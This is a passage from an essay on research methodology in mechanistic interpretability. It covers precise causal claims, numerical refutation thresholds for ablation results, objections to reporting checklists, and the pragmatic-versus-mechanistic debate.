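Vague verbs can be useful early in a project, when a researcher is looking for leads and can't yet name a threshold. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work. A researcher can also report exploratory results precisely without making a stronger claim: "In a sweep of 144 heads on 100 sentences, silencing H had the third-largest effect, a drop of 0.8. We have not tested it on new sentences." The report should mention the missing test because a head can rank near the top of a small sweep partly by luck, so its effect will often be smaller when remeasured.

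Another worry is that authors will fill in any checklist without thinking. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should learn to distinguish real assumptions from boilerplate, but their copy-and-paste templates for methods sections could make boilerplate easier to produce. They also exempt papers that avoid causal vocabulary, so authors could escape the protocol by writing "is associated with". Many readers would still take that phrase as causal, as Haber and colleagues found in medicine.

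Lin and Liu's precedent from econometrics is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the protocol would improve interpretability papers. A numerical threshold for refuting a claim is probably harder to turn into boilerplate than a list of limitations. "Our results may not generalise" could go in any paper, but "a drop of less than 0.2 on these sentences would refute this claim" applies to one experiment.

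Critics can also object that the thresholds are arbitrary. Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds in their own framework for evaluating interpretability methods may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration. A threshold borrowed from elsewhere may also not suit the model being tested. Mechanistic Validity counts a component as necessary if removing it lowers the score by more than 10% and removing a random component lowers it by less than 5%. In the four-head model, silencing A lowers the score by 15% and silencing D lowers it by 22.5%. But silencing one of the other three heads at random lowers it by an average of 8.3% in the test for A and 5.8% in the test for D, so neither head passes. The rule makes more sense for a network with hundreds of heads, most of which have very little effect on the score.

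A threshold can be arbitrary and still make a claim refutable. Nothing in the network makes 0.2 a better minimum than 0.15 or 0.3, but once the researcher has committed to 0.2, a reliably smaller effect counts against her claim. She should also report the effect and its interval, so that a reader who prefers a minimum of 20% can see that H, at 15%, falls short.

A researcher can make the threshold less arbitrary by basing it on the claim's purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no single level of precision is right for interpreting a network, because guaranteeing a model's safety requires more precision than monitoring or steering it. A researcher who plans to disable a behaviour by removing H could set the threshold at the highest rate of the behaviour she would tolerate.

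A researcher can also protect a claim from a bad result by blaming the test. Mechanistic Validity's *philosophy of science* points out that a small ablation effect might mean that the component isn't part of the circuit, that the ablation method was unsuitable, or that the prompts didn't engage the mechanism. This is a good reason to include the method and the prompts in the claim. If the claim is "silencing H in this way on these prompts lowers the score by at least 0.2", the researcher can't blame the method or the prompts for a smaller drop. The researcher may still believe that H matters on other prompts, but that is a new claim and needs its own test.

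The pragmatic view is a more basic challenge. Joshi and colleagues describe a 2025 argument by Nanda and colleagues that researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would advance some larger goal, and judge their methods by the results. On this view, whether a circuit claim is exactly right matters less than whether it helps someone detect deception or fix a fault. The essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* contrasts this with the view of Leo Gao, who defends a longer-term search for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour and hopes that deeper understanding will carry over to new models. The essay argues that the two sides keep disagreeing because the field has no agreed end goal.

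Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which stopped working well when the data changed, and edits to stored facts that disappeared when someone rephrased the question. This is a good argument against assuming that a method will keep working, but researchers can check for such failures by testing on new data, without knowing the mechanism. A mechanistic claim is more useful when nobody can test the important cases in advance, although its predictions for them could still be wrong.

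The pragmatic view doesn't justify vague verbs, though. "Adding this direction raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 90% on these prompts" is a claim about usefulness, and a second trial could refute it. The author doesn't need to add that the direction "is responsible for" refusal. An author who does add this, perhaps to explain why the method should also work on new kinds of harmful request, also needs to say what result would refute that explanation.
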